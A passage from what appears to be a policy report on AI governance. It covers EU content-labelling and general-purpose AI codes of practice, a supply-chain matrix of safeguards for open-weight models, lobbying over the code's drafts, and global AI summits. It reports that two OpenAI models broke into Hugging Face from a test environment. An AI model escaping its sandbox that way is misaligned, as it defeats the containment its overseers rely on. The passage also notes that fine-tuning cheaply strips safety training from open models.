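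By 18 November the European Commission had listed 266 signatories. The provider section had 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the deployer section had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Public bodies, including the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors, also signed as deployers. The signatories have promised to comply, but it is too early to tell whether audiences notice or trust the labels.

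Labels also do little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, since the harm does not depend on viewers believing it. Legislators addressed this harm by banning "nudifier" apps from December 2026, in the same amendment that delayed the marking duty, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* notes. The 2021 study had used such an app as an example of misuse, but prohibiting these apps required public authority.

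### How much the voluntary work shaped the code

The Partnership on AI joined the working groups and submitted recommendations based on its framework and case studies. It wrote *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* before the final version of the code appeared, so readers can compare some of its requests with the result.

| The Partnership's request | The final code |
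|---|---|
| Three layers of marking: watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints, which let software recognise a known file | Requires the first two for most media; fingerprints are optional |
| Different levels of access to detectors, to make evasion harder | Gives the public access in most cases; allows limits for less reliable detectors |
| A standard icon that leads to more information | Requires a standard "AI" icon or equivalent; encourages the extra information |
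| Marking in the underlying model | Encourages it |

The first draft of the code suggested marking at the model level (last row), but a later draft removed it. The Partnership objected that leading companies had broadly supported the idea in 2023 and that the drafters had dropped it after a short consultation, though it accepted that a requirement could burden small and open-source developers. The final code encourages model-level marking, but there is no public evidence that the Partnership's objection was the reason.

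The matches elsewhere are weak evidence of influence. The draft already had two layers of marking and a common icon when the Partnership commented on it, and many other participants could have asked for the same things. The final code does not mention the Partnership. The division between providers and deployers comes from the Act, and the Commission had proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes almost two years before the framework appeared.

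The voluntary work may have done more to prepare companies than to change the text. Meta (2026), which had not signed the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI, said that signing this one fitted its work with other companies through the Partnership and a coalition that develops standards for recording where content came from. This is Meta's own account of its motives. Only two of the framework's ten launch partners, OpenAI and Synthesia, were on the list of signatories in November, although some of the others may have few duties under Article 50.

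The two documents differ most in how they treat distributors. The framework gave them nine of its 20 practices, including finding harmful synthetic media and acting on it. The code could not require the same of platforms because it was written to explain Article 50, which places the marking and labelling duties on providers and deployers. Platforms' duties to reduce wider risks come from another law, the Digital Services Act.

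## Open-weight models: assigning safeguards along the supply chain

The European rules put the marking duty on the company that offers an image generator. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home may not need such a company, because the developer has published the model's weights, or trained parameters, for anyone to download.

A developer that keeps its weights private can see what users ask for, block an account or switch the model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an extreme case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

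Once people have copied a model onto their own computers, the developer cannot monitor those copies or take them back. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one powerful model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

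Preventing harm from these models therefore requires action by others besides the developer. The Partnership on AI published its first guidance on releasing models safely in October 2023. More than 40 institutions helped to develop it, but it covered only the organisations that train and release models, according to the Partnership's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*.

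### The workshop of April 2024

On 11 April 2024 the Partnership and GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, brought together 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society. The opening remarks came from an official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that had just collected public comments on open models.

The conveners asked how to reduce harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility", taking for granted that developers would keep publishing weights. They also asked which actors were best suited to carry out each measure, which is close to asking for an actor map.

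The results appeared that July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and "value chain" means much the same here as supply chain. The acknowledgements name 28 people who attended the workshop, reviewed the text or helped in other ways. By their listed employers, 12 worked for companies, ten for non-profit organisations and six for universities. Four worked at GitHub, one of the hosting services to which the report assigns duties. None worked for a government, for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or for Meta, whose Llama models were then among the best-known open-weight models. The report does not name every attendee, however, so people from all three may have attended.

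### From chips to users

The map has nine kinds of actor:

| Actor | What it does | Examples given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing providers | Supply chips and cloud servers | Nvidia, Google Cloud |
| Data providers | Supply the material that models learn from | Common Crawl, Scale AI |
| Model providers | Train models and publish the weights | Meta, Mistral, Allen Institute for AI |
| Hosting services | Let people download models or run them online | GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai |
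| Adapters | Fine-tune models or make them work on other hardware | The makers of Meditron, a medical version of Llama |
| Application developers | Build models into chatbots and other products | Midjourney |
| Distribution platforms | Carry the applications and what people make with them | Facebook, Apple's App Store |
| Users | Use the products at work or at home | Finance companies, patients |
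| Evaluators and tool makers | Test, audit and manage models at several stages | METR, MLCommons |

Srikumar and colleagues warn that the supply chain is not linear. Some models reach an application without fine-tuning, and one company may occupy several positions. An actor's capability also depends on exactly what it does. A hosting service that runs models online can monitor their use much as an application developer can, but one that only offers downloads cannot see how the models are used afterwards.

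With a closed model, a single company often fills most of these roles. That makes it easier to hold someone accountable, but it also concentrates control. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* says policymakers often understand this arrangement better than the open one, and recommends the map for that reason.

### Fifteen safeguards, four columns

Srikumar and colleagues then set 15 safeguards against four of the nine actors. Ten of the safeguards prevent harm, two detect it and three respond to it. For each one, the matrix marks the actors with primary responsibility and those whose role "merits exploration". These are seven of the rows, with totals for all 15:

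| Safeguard | Model providers | Adapters | Hosting services | Application developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevent:** filter training data | Primary | To explore | – | – |
| **Prevent:** test for safety and misuse | Primary | To explore | – | To explore |
| **Prevent:** moderate hosted models | – | – | Primary | – |
| **Prevent:** add protections for a particular use | – | Primary | – | Primary |
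| **Detect:** monitor misuse and feedback | Primary | To explore | To explore | Primary |
| **Detect:** open channels for reporting incidents | Primary | To explore | Primary | Primary |
| **Respond:** plan for incidents and for retiring a model | Primary | To explore | Primary | – |
| *All 15: primary* | *12* | *1* | *5* | *6* |
| *All 15: to explore* | *0* | *7* | *2* | *1* |

The columns were new, but most of the safeguards were familiar. Many came from the 2023 guidance, and others are listed with citations to comments that Meta, GitHub, Mozilla and university researchers had sent to the US government.

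Even so, most of the responsibility falls on model providers, who are primary actors for 12 safeguards and the only primary actor for seven. Adapters' responsibilities are the least settled, with one firm duty and seven open questions. This is a serious gap, because adapters can remove protections the provider built in. Srikumar and colleagues say adapters may deserve closer attention from policymakers as this part of the chain matures.

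About six of the 15 safeguards are technical, such as filtering data or building identifying "fingerprints" into the weights. The other nine are mainly social, including licences, moderation and reports on misuse. The group clearly considered more than changes to the model, but none of its safeguards needs public authority.

The notes on each safeguard describe its possible side effects. A licence that forbids harmful uses conflicts with the open-source norm of not restricting use, so it may push people towards less restricted models and reduce investment in the safest ones. Hosting services could check a model's documentation before publishing the model, but this would slow down developers who release many versions and might turn the service from a neutral platform into a publisher. Hosting companies are well placed to notice this last problem, but they also have an interest in raising it.

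### Intimate images, actor by actor

Srikumar and colleagues illustrate the map with non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual pictures of real people that someone makes or shares without their consent. Each actor has something to do:

- Model providers can choose their training data carefully and screen it for harmful content.
- Providers and adapters can add filters that stop a model from generating such images.
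- Hosting services can enforce their rules against models that someone has tailored for this purpose.
- Application developers can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse.
- Social media platforms can limit the spread of the images.

The protection this gives depends on the route an abuser takes. Suppose the model's filter, the host's moderation, the application's detection and the platform's checks each independently stop half of the attempts that reach them. Someone who has to get past all four succeeds one time in sixteen. Someone who already has the weights, removes the filter and runs the model at home faces only the platform's checks, and succeeds half the time. If that person sends the image privately to the victim's colleagues, none of the four checks applies.

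In the prose example, the platform may therefore be the last actor able to help, but the matrix of duties has no column for distribution platforms.

### Actors without a column

The matrix also omits computing providers, data providers, evaluators and users. Omitting evaluators is awkward because Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that outside testing needs "a mature ecosystem of skilled actors", yet no actor in the matrix is responsible for creating one.

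A separate diagram puts four more groups outside the chain: holders of rights in data, researchers, watchdogs such as the media and unions, and "AI subjects" such as medical patients and people under surveillance. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image would be an AI subject. She can use a company's reporting channel if she can find out which company to contact, but the matrix includes no way for her to make anyone respond.

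Governments appear in neither diagram. The text mentions them alongside journalists, as outsiders who can investigate, press for responsible practices and drive regulatory reform. Hosting services and application developers might report severe cases to the authorities, but no row covers what the authorities should do next. Srikumar and colleagues treated policymakers more as readers of the map than as actors on it, even though they knew laws were coming. Their opening mentions European codes of practice and American state bills on who is liable when someone changes a model.

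The missing column matters in practice because a government could make an adapter liable for removing a safeguard, pay for independent testing or prohibit a whole class of product, as the European Union has since done with "nudifier" apps. Workshop participants could have thought of these options without officials among them, but they had little reason to develop them because the conveners were updating voluntary guidance for companies.

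### When several actors are responsible

With the matrix, as with the Partnership's widely shared deepfake recommendations, each actor may leave the work to the others. Srikumar and colleagues cite research on this problem by David Gray Widder, Michael Veale and others. They say that actors need ways to communicate and work together, and that those further down the chain need better documentation. The matrix's primary marks also help by separating the actors who should lead from those who might assist.

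The matrix assigns responsibility most clearly for prevention, where eight of the ten safeguards have a single primary actor. All five safeguards for detecting and responding to harm have two or three primary actors, and the matrix does not put them in order. For example, the model provider, the hosting service and the application developer each have primary responsibility for having a reporting channel, but if a victim reports an image to all three, none has clear responsibility for resolving the case.

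The problem persisted in 2025, when *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a later Partnership report by Pratt and Tanjaya, found that the lack of agreed responsibilities for recording what models do after release often led to "finger-pointing". The report also found that the necessary information is split up, because application developers have data on use but may be unable to share it for privacy or competitive reasons, while model providers may lack access to it. It recommended shared norms, and rules from policymakers where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests. Rules such as the AI Act's duties on deepfakes address the problem more firmly than communication alone.

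### What model providers took up

In November 2024 the Partnership on AI added the map and the 15 safeguards to its main guidance, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). According to the expanded version, public comments had highlighted the need to look beyond model providers. The text is almost unchanged, but the revised lists of actors drop hosting services from the monitoring row and name them as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting, which looks like a copying error.

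The best evidence of uptake comes from the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It covers 13 organisations, which Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists as Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They broke four practices into 19 smaller activities, then rated the progress of the leading organisations and of the rest:

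| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate (the published summary gives both) |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report sexual abuse images of children, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. As a result, nobody can tell from these disclosures how well safeguards against intimate images of adults are working.

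Reporting is particularly weak for open-weight models. Companies that host their own services can study how people use them while protecting privacy. For open models, the Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting their effects is hard to put into practice, so less is reported. The year before, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracked and shared how people use such models.

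These ratings cover only part of the matrix. They concern public reporting, which overlaps with monitoring, incident channels and transparency reports, and provide little evidence of whether companies filter data or moderate models. They also assess organisations only as model providers. No comparable review covers adapters, hosting services or application developers, the three groups the workshop added.

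*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that model providers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, and that companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Some of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the index had new indicators that year. The Partnership's work has had some influence on government, at least as a reference. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) says that a report by the US standards agency NIST cited the Partnership's 2025 study.

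### The map in late 2026

The workshop's examples of model providers were all American or European. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in summer 2025 and then widened their lead. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026.

A matrix that relies on model providers for 12 of 15 safeguards now relies heavily on companies with poor safety records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Alibaba and Z.ai a D-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral an F. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its grades cover much more than open releases. Still, the grades give little reason to assume that these providers will implement their safeguards unprompted.

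Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of model downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Srikumar and colleagues noted that small organisations may struggle to afford safety measures. Hobbyists who publish fine-tuned models are even less likely to run tests or staff a reporting channel.

Open-weight models have also become more dangerous. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The Partnership had advised providers of frontier models to begin with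 restricted access, and none of the three checklists in its expanded guidance covers the open release of one.

Some providers follow similar advice. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says that release is irreversible and describes using staged releases to give defenders time to prepare. But one provider's staged releases cannot make up for another provider publishing everything at once.

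The US government has meanwhile turned to measures that the matrix does not cover. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on public procurement instead of a general prohibition. In November the government also tightened Chinese developers' access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. The procurement bans work through users, and the chip restrictions work through computing providers. The 2024 map includes both groups, so it was a better guide to where governments could act than the matrix drawn from it.

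Chip controls may slow the next model, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A procurement ban covers those copies, but only within public bodies and only if officials can identify them. The House committees found them hard to identify because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Fingerprints in the weights might help, but the matrix assigns that safeguard only to the model provider.

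## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The 2024 workshop on open-weight models could only advise providers. Later that year, the European Union brought together a much larger mixed group to help spell out duties that its AI Act makes compulsory. The resulting General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025. It covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and is separate from the later code on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

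### What the law requires

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, share some of it with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

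To count as systemic under the Act, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Much of the later argument was about which of these two conditions should matter more.

The code explains how to carry out these duties, because the Act gives little detail. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission promises signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and more certainty. As with the labelling code, companies that do not sign must prove compliance in another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

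### A year of drafting

The Commission's AI Office convened the group. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office required them to have no financial interests in the outcome. Lacourt (2024), in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists the subjects of the four working groups:

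- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical ways to reduce those risks
- ways for companies to govern them

The work went through three drafts:

| Date | Step | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | First consultation | 427 by the chairs' count, more than 430 by the Commission's |
| 30 September 2024 | Online opening with nearly 1,000 participants | – |
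| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Not given separately |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, about ten weeks after the legal deadline | – |

On the day the code was published, the Commission cited just over 1,000 stakeholders, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025). It later raised the figure to more than 1,400 participants, a total that covers the whole process from July 2024 and includes the member states represented on the AI Board. The Commission does not explain how it reached this total. Adding the roughly 430 consultation responses to the nearly 1,000 people at the opening would give about the same number, but would count twice anyone who did both.

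Neither figure is a count of organisations. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, puts the number of approved organisations at nearly 400.

### Who could decide, and who could refuse

| Actor | Power over the code | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | Wrote every draft and the final text | Needed official approval, and companies willing to sign |
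| Model providers | Met the chairs in separate workshops; could refuse to sign | Must obey the Act either way |
| Other participants | Commented in writing and in the working groups | Could not attend the providers' workshops or block the text |
| European Commission | Chose the chairs, ran the process, judged the result and enforces the Act | Could not make a company sign |
| Member states, through the AI Board | Met the chairs; judged the result with the Commission | Did not write the text |

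The process was multistakeholder in the weaker of the word's two senses, since a few people consulted everyone else and then decided. They did not need unanimity, so no single participant could veto a sentence. But the companies together had something close to a veto, because the code would have been of little use if no leading developer signed it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without their signatures.

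### Two disputes, draft by draft

Discrimination and outside evaluation were two of the most disputed subjects.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One of six listed systemic risks | Proposed, with little detail on who would qualify |
| Second draft | Still on the main list | Required in certain cases, unless the provider can justify not arranging it |
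| Third draft | On a list for "potential consideration" | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final text | Not one of four named risks, but providers must consider it | Required, with two exceptions |

The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, lists the original six risks as discrimination, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, and manipulation.

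The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept illegal discrimination on the main list, with the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions as one example. It placed privacy violations, child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images in a second tier of risks that providers only had to consider.

Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the second tier too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they argued for this in identical wording in confidential papers to member states. The third draft included the change.

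The timing suggests that lobbying worked but does not prove it. The first part of the Act's definition gave the chairs a legal argument for a shorter list. They also explained in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) that they wanted the process for identifying risks to remain "practical and feasible".

Rights groups protested within weeks. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), 5Rights, Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others answered three arguments for the new list:

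- **Companies already used similar safety frameworks.** The groups replied that all but one of the frameworks cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse content.
- **Harms to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models.** They replied that the Act makes model providers assess every systemic risk, whatever duties other companies have.
- **Systemic risks must result from advanced capabilities.** They replied that the definition names fundamental rights, and pointed out that politicians who had negotiated the Act had also objected to the draft.

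Some of the criticism came from industry, where companies did not all want the same code. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called the choice of risks and the weaker transparency rules concerning for smaller actors.

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this main list. But signatories must also consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and intimate images.

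If a general-purpose model marked down job applicants for gaps in employment, as the invented hiring tool did, the second draft would have required its provider to assess the risk of illegal discrimination. The third draft would have required this only if the harm was foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities. The rights groups won a requirement in the final text that the provider consider the risk, but the provider still makes the first judgement and may conclude that the risk is not systemic, perhaps because older and weaker models have the same bias.

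Providers had less success in resisting outside evaluation. According to the chairs' notes to the second draft, providers argued that there were too few established evaluators for a strict requirement, and that such a requirement might turn into a system of prior approval and could be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted compulsory testing before release.

The chairs kept the requirement for outside assessment but softened it. They specified when a provider needed one and made clear that the provider could disagree with the assessor's recommendations. The results were due only when the model went on the market, so that submitting them would not look like asking for permission.

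Under the final text, a provider does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

When evaluators do take part, providers must give them adequate time, information and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Providers may not store or analyse the tests without the evaluators' permission.

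### A code for one kind of actor

After both disputes, providers still had a duty to examine their own models. The safety chapter has ten commitments: three on assessing risks, two on safeguards and security, and five on governance, such as assigning responsibility within the company and reporting incidents. Only the two on safeguards and security are mainly technical fixes. The others change how a company organises its work and accounts for it, and would be social solutions if the law did not back them.

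The European Parliament and the member states had already done the governmental part by deciding on the duties, the fines and the regulator. The mixed group then helped work out what the duties meant in practice.

They had also decided whom the code would address. Samwald and colleagues state that the safety chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, "and not AI systems". Other actors appear mainly as parties for providers to work with, such as companies that modify models and "expert or lay representatives of civil society". Product makers, copyright holders and researchers took part in the drafting, but they could help regulate only the conduct of model providers.

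The code covered only model providers, which narrowed the range of solutions from the start, probably more than any later lobbying did. The argument over discrimination was partly about which actor is best placed to prevent it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them. But some unfair treatment becomes visible only when an employer uses a finished product on real people. A code with a wider scope could have had the provider test the model for bias and the employer check whom it rejected, but this one could only put discrimination on the provider's list or leave it off.

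The exception for missing evaluators has a similar weakness. Because the code is for providers, it can specify what a company should do when it finds no evaluator to hire, but it cannot require governments to fund more evaluators.

The narrow scope has advantages, since a code for a few dozen companies can be more specific than one for everybody. Other parts of the Act deal with product makers and employers, but they are running late. Legislators have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, until December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Until then, rejected job applicants will have to rely mainly on older laws against discrimination.

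### The complaint about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on lobby papers and interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages". Model providers could talk to the chairs in separate workshops, which the other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American.

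In the larger meetings, ordinary participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process.

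Participants could not easily find out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. A group can hardly draw an actor map together if its members do not know who is in it.

The investigation also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. They prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners took the matter to the European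 Ombudsman.

The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) explains the separate workshops by calling providers the code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason to hold them, since providers know best how long it takes, for example, to give an outsider secure access to a model, but it does not justify keeping others from learning what providers said. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the Commission promised all participants the minutes, but the investigators' sources said they had not received them.

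The chairs defended the process in their drafts. They stressed their independence, said participants' comments had led to "substantial changes", and added notes explaining many of them. The notes usefully report the arguments for and against outside evaluation, but they mostly refer to "stakeholders" or "providers" and do not name individual companies, so outsiders can't trace a change to whoever asked for it.

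Companies thought the process put them at a disadvantage. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google and the campaigners could both be right, since Google was counting participants and the campaigners were comparing access. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as led by civil society and warned of "overly prescriptive" rules. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened innovation.

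They had help from outside the process. The United States mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, according to Euronews (2025). The political mood in Brussels had also changed since the Act's adoption. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes a Commission that was now promising to cut red tape and catch up with competitors.

Companies did win concessions. Besides the change on discrimination, the third draft replaced a duty to run copyright checks on third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". One participant from a non-profit said the industry had fought much harder over copyright than over outside evaluation. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that a few leading American companies had privileged access near the end of the process. *Regulating AI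 Agents* (2026) concludes that industry significantly shaped the code and that providers have considerable discretion in carrying it out.

But the companies did not get everything they wanted. The final text brought back a duty to consider risks to fundamental rights, and outside evaluation survived every draft. The campaigners published before either result was known. The Partnership on AI contributed to all four working groups, and its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the code reflects most of its recommendations. Companies help to fund the Partnership, so its satisfaction is little evidence of how groups such as Article 19 fared. CCIA, an industry association, complained that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden".

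The drafts show the influence of both sides more clearly than the value of bringing them together. They show which demands succeeded, but do not identify any measure that came out of discussion between, say, a developer and a writers' group. Participants had few chances to work one out because the workshops were separate and the plenaries were muted.

### Signatures and enforcement

The Commission and the AI Board approved the code just before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

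Meta refused to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, have not signed either. The law applies to any of their general-purpose models on the European market, but the code's more detailed commitments do not bind them.

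Providers had a year to adjust before the Commission could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as under the labelling rules (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

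The regulator is small for this job: *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. It also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, Gao reports. OpenAI had signed the code, but the break-in may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law.

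On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from December 2026, Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have their documentation ready. The office has also opened three reporting channels: one for whistleblowers, one for companies that build on a model to report a provider that has not met its duties, and one for anyone to complain about a suspected breach. A rejected job applicant who had no part in drafting the code can therefore complain to the regulator, provided she knows which model was behind the decision.

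## The AI summits and the United Nations dialogue

The European Union's code rests on a law that the Commission can enforce. Nobody has that authority over AI worldwide, so governments have mostly met to talk, at a series of summits since 2023, each with a different host, and also at a United Nations forum since July 2026. Governments decide who else can take part in the summits and the forum.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

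Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in 2024. France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits' names changed roughly in line with their agendas. The early meetings focused on severe risks from the most advanced models and on safety research. The Paris summit also covered public-interest AI, and the New Delhi summit focused mainly on access to AI resources, inclusion and sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to shape the AI it uses without depending on foreign companies.

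Civil society gained access over the same period, though unevenly. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that few civil society groups took part at Bletchley. Paris had a multistakeholder steering committee and working groups, but their influence varied and the organisers restricted entry to the main event. Sarkar (2026) reports in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* that critics complained France had invited few civil society and academic organisations, and even fewer from the Global Majority. "Global Majority" refers to the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up more than 80% of the world's population.

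The New Delhi summit was the most open of the four. The public could attend, and the Indian government set up working groups, accredited outside events and put civil society sessions on the main programme. But the government kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, including China and the United States. Hickok and colleagues welcome the declaration's attention to access and local innovation, but say it neglects human rights and provides no way to check whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments.

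The host probably did more to change the summit agenda than the wider guest list did, since India was the first host from the Global Majority and framed the summit itself. Hickok and colleagues say that wider engagement also helped to bring in subjects such as equity and sovereignty. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, in consultations before the UN's 2026 meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If summit participants had similar priorities, the move from safety towards access followed the wishes of governments more than those of the newly invited groups.

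### MAP-AI in Delhi

The project Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) tried to turn this access into influence. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, rights groups and academics, runs it with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi.

Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists seven preparatory events between June and December 2025, in cities from Oslo to Cape Town and Buenos Aires. On 16 February 2026, during the week of the summit, close to 300 people attended a closed forum for academics, civil society and others outside government and business. The next day, more than 400 people from over 55 countries attended a mixed meeting, which India recognised as an official side event. The project helped 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global Majority,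 attend the summit.

The organisers list 360 participants at the mixed meeting by sector: 144 came from civil society, 55 from foundations, 46 from governments, and 42 from companies or their associations. The regional balance was less unusual. About 71 people came from North America, more than from Africa (56) or Latin America (21), even though the project exists partly to strengthen voices from those two regions. The project was also meant to counter company power, yet its sponsors included Google, Amazon and Airbnb, though this does not show that they influenced the discussion.

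The preparatory events produced an account of what different actors should do, which Mago and Tewari, in *Insights Document*, wrote up before the summit:

| Actor | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Governments | Set up databases of AI incidents and guidelines that help to hold the right actor responsible |
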